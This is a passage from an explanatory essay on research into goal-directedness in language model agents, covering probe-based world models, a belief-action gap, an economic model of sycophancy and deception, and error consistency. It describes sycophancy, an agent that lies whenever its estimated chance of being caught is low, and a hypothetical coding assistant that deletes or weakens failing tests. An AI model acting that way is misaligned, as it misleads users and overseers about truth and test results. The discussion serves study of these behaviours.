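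The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. A low score may not mean that a model pursues goals weakly, because the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing those goals very well. The method also assumes that models try hard at the small tasks. A model that was careless on those too would look less able than it is, and its score would be too high.

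### Measuring goals against beliefs

An action that leads away from the goal may still make sense given what the agent believes, like the walk to the closed café. If the agent is an AI system, an observer can look for those beliefs in its internal activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model received the whole grid as text and had to move to a goal square, in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15.

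Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small network that reads the model's internal activity and predicts what is in each square. These predictions form a rough map of the squares as the model seems to represent them. The map was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and on average it placed the model and the goal each less than two steps from their true positions.

They then worked out the best moves on this map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map, ranging from 37 per cent in mazes to 88 per cent in grids with few walls. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than indifference to the goal.

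I would not lean on the 58 per cent too heavily, though.

There are only four moves, and often two of them lead towards the goal, so even an inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. The map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did (82.5 per cent against about 87 per cent). When the researchers altered the activity at the points the probe reads, one layer at a time, the model's choices did not change. The probe may be reading information that the model doesn't use there.

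Some of the behavioural tests were informative without a probe. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, while rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the mistakes came from limited ability. More strangely, when a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

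An observer might conclude that the model wants keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't fully override that association. A mistaken belief that the key would be useful later could produce the same detours.

### When a model does not act on what it knows

So far, the observer has assumed that the system acts on its beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this with the same model, in a 9 × 9 grid where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They define the gap as:

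belief–action gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken)

Both expected values use the model's own beliefs. Suppose the model believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the door is on its left and a 20 per cent chance that it is on its right, and a step towards the door is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so a model that goes right has a gap of 0.6. A model that goes left has no gap, even if the door turns out to be on the right.

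Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the model's beliefs, and inferred its values from its moves by assuming noisy rationality. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning did not seem to improve the model's representation of the grid. In situations absent from the probes' training data, the probes identified the model's exact position 35 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 13 per cent afterwards.

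The inferred values are a weak point because they predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before it reasoned and 45 per cent afterwards, while guessing would predict 25 per cent. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the observer's mistakes about what the model values.

Direct questions avoid this problem. In three cases the researchers describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly said that the way was blocked. An observer who assumed that the model acts on its beliefs would have inferred that it had not noticed the wall. The model also often changed its preferred move while reasoning, but only 14 of 682 such changes coincided with any of its answers about the current state of the grid switching between right and wrong.

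The text of the model's reasoning had much more influence. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that matched that reasoning, and only 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made in the current grid.

### Bad behaviour from a wrong world model

A system that does act on its beliefs can keep misbehaving if it can't form the right ones. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory from economics to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The paper models an agent that wants only approval and can either agree with the user or honestly correct them. The agent assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a world in which users usually like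 both.

The agent picks the θ that best fits the responses it gets:

θ = (share of agreement × approval rate of agreement) + (share of honesty × (1 − approval rate of honesty))

Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of honest answers and 60 per cent of sycophantic ones. An agent that is always sycophantic sees 60 per cent approval, wrongly concludes that honesty would get only 40 per cent, and stays sycophantic. An agent that is always honest sees 80 per cent approval and stays honest. Either habit can last, even though honesty gets more approval.

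| Approval of honesty | Approval of agreement | Agent with an accurate model | Agent with the one-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | Honest | Honest |
| 80% | 60% | Honest | Either habit can last |
| 40% | 30% | Honest | Can switch back and forth |
| 40% | 60% | Agrees | Agrees |

The one-number agent is sure to become honest only if users approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of sycophantic ones. The same mathematics applies to an agent that confuses fluent answers with true ones.

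Xu and colleagues also model deception. Suppose a successful lie is worth 10 to an agent, honesty 5, and being caught −10. Lying is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 25 per cent. If the real chance is 40 per cent, the agent should be honest. But if it cannot believe in any risk above 20 per cent, it will go on lying however often it is caught, because 20 per cent is the closest it can get to the evidence. If it can believe in risks from 10 to 50 per cent, it will learn not to lie constantly, though it may still lie sometimes. If it can only believe in risks of 30 per cent or more, it will always be honest.

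The persistent liar and the honest agent have the same goals, so an observer who attributed the lies to a taste for deception would be wrong. The observer would also be wrong to try catching more of the lies, because that leaves this agent's behaviour unchanged. Xu and colleagues play down the effect of penalties too, but a harsher penalty can work in their formula. If being caught had a value of −40, lying would be worthwhile only at a risk below 10 per cent, so an agent that believed the risk was 20 per cent would stop.

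The theorems assume that the environment stays the same, that the agent learns from the results of its own actions, and that it chooses whatever its current beliefs favour. Most importantly, they assume that there are some beliefs the agent can never adopt. The theorems show that such an agent can get stuck, but they don't show that language models are such agents. Xu and colleagues report that six families of language models behaved as the theory predicts, although other beliefs or goals might lead to the same choices.

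### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system with the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, whereas one that is merely unreliable should fail in different ways each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. A coding model that always passes the same half of its tests has an error-incoherence of 0, while one that passes each test half the time has an error-incoherence of 50 per cent. On a single test that a model can only pass or fail, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a higher figure means a better model.

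In their main experiments, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these areas, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might have been because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

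Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they could reach it reliably.

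Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence for this is limited, because nearly all their tasks had a clear right answer and, in their view, the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that bias would come to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing.

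A consistent error can come from a false belief rather than a wrong goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief about chemistry. A system with a wrong goal can also look inconsistent. For example, a coding assistant whose goal is a clean test report might leave a bug unfixed in every run, but delete the failing test in one, weaken it in another and write a special case for it in a third.
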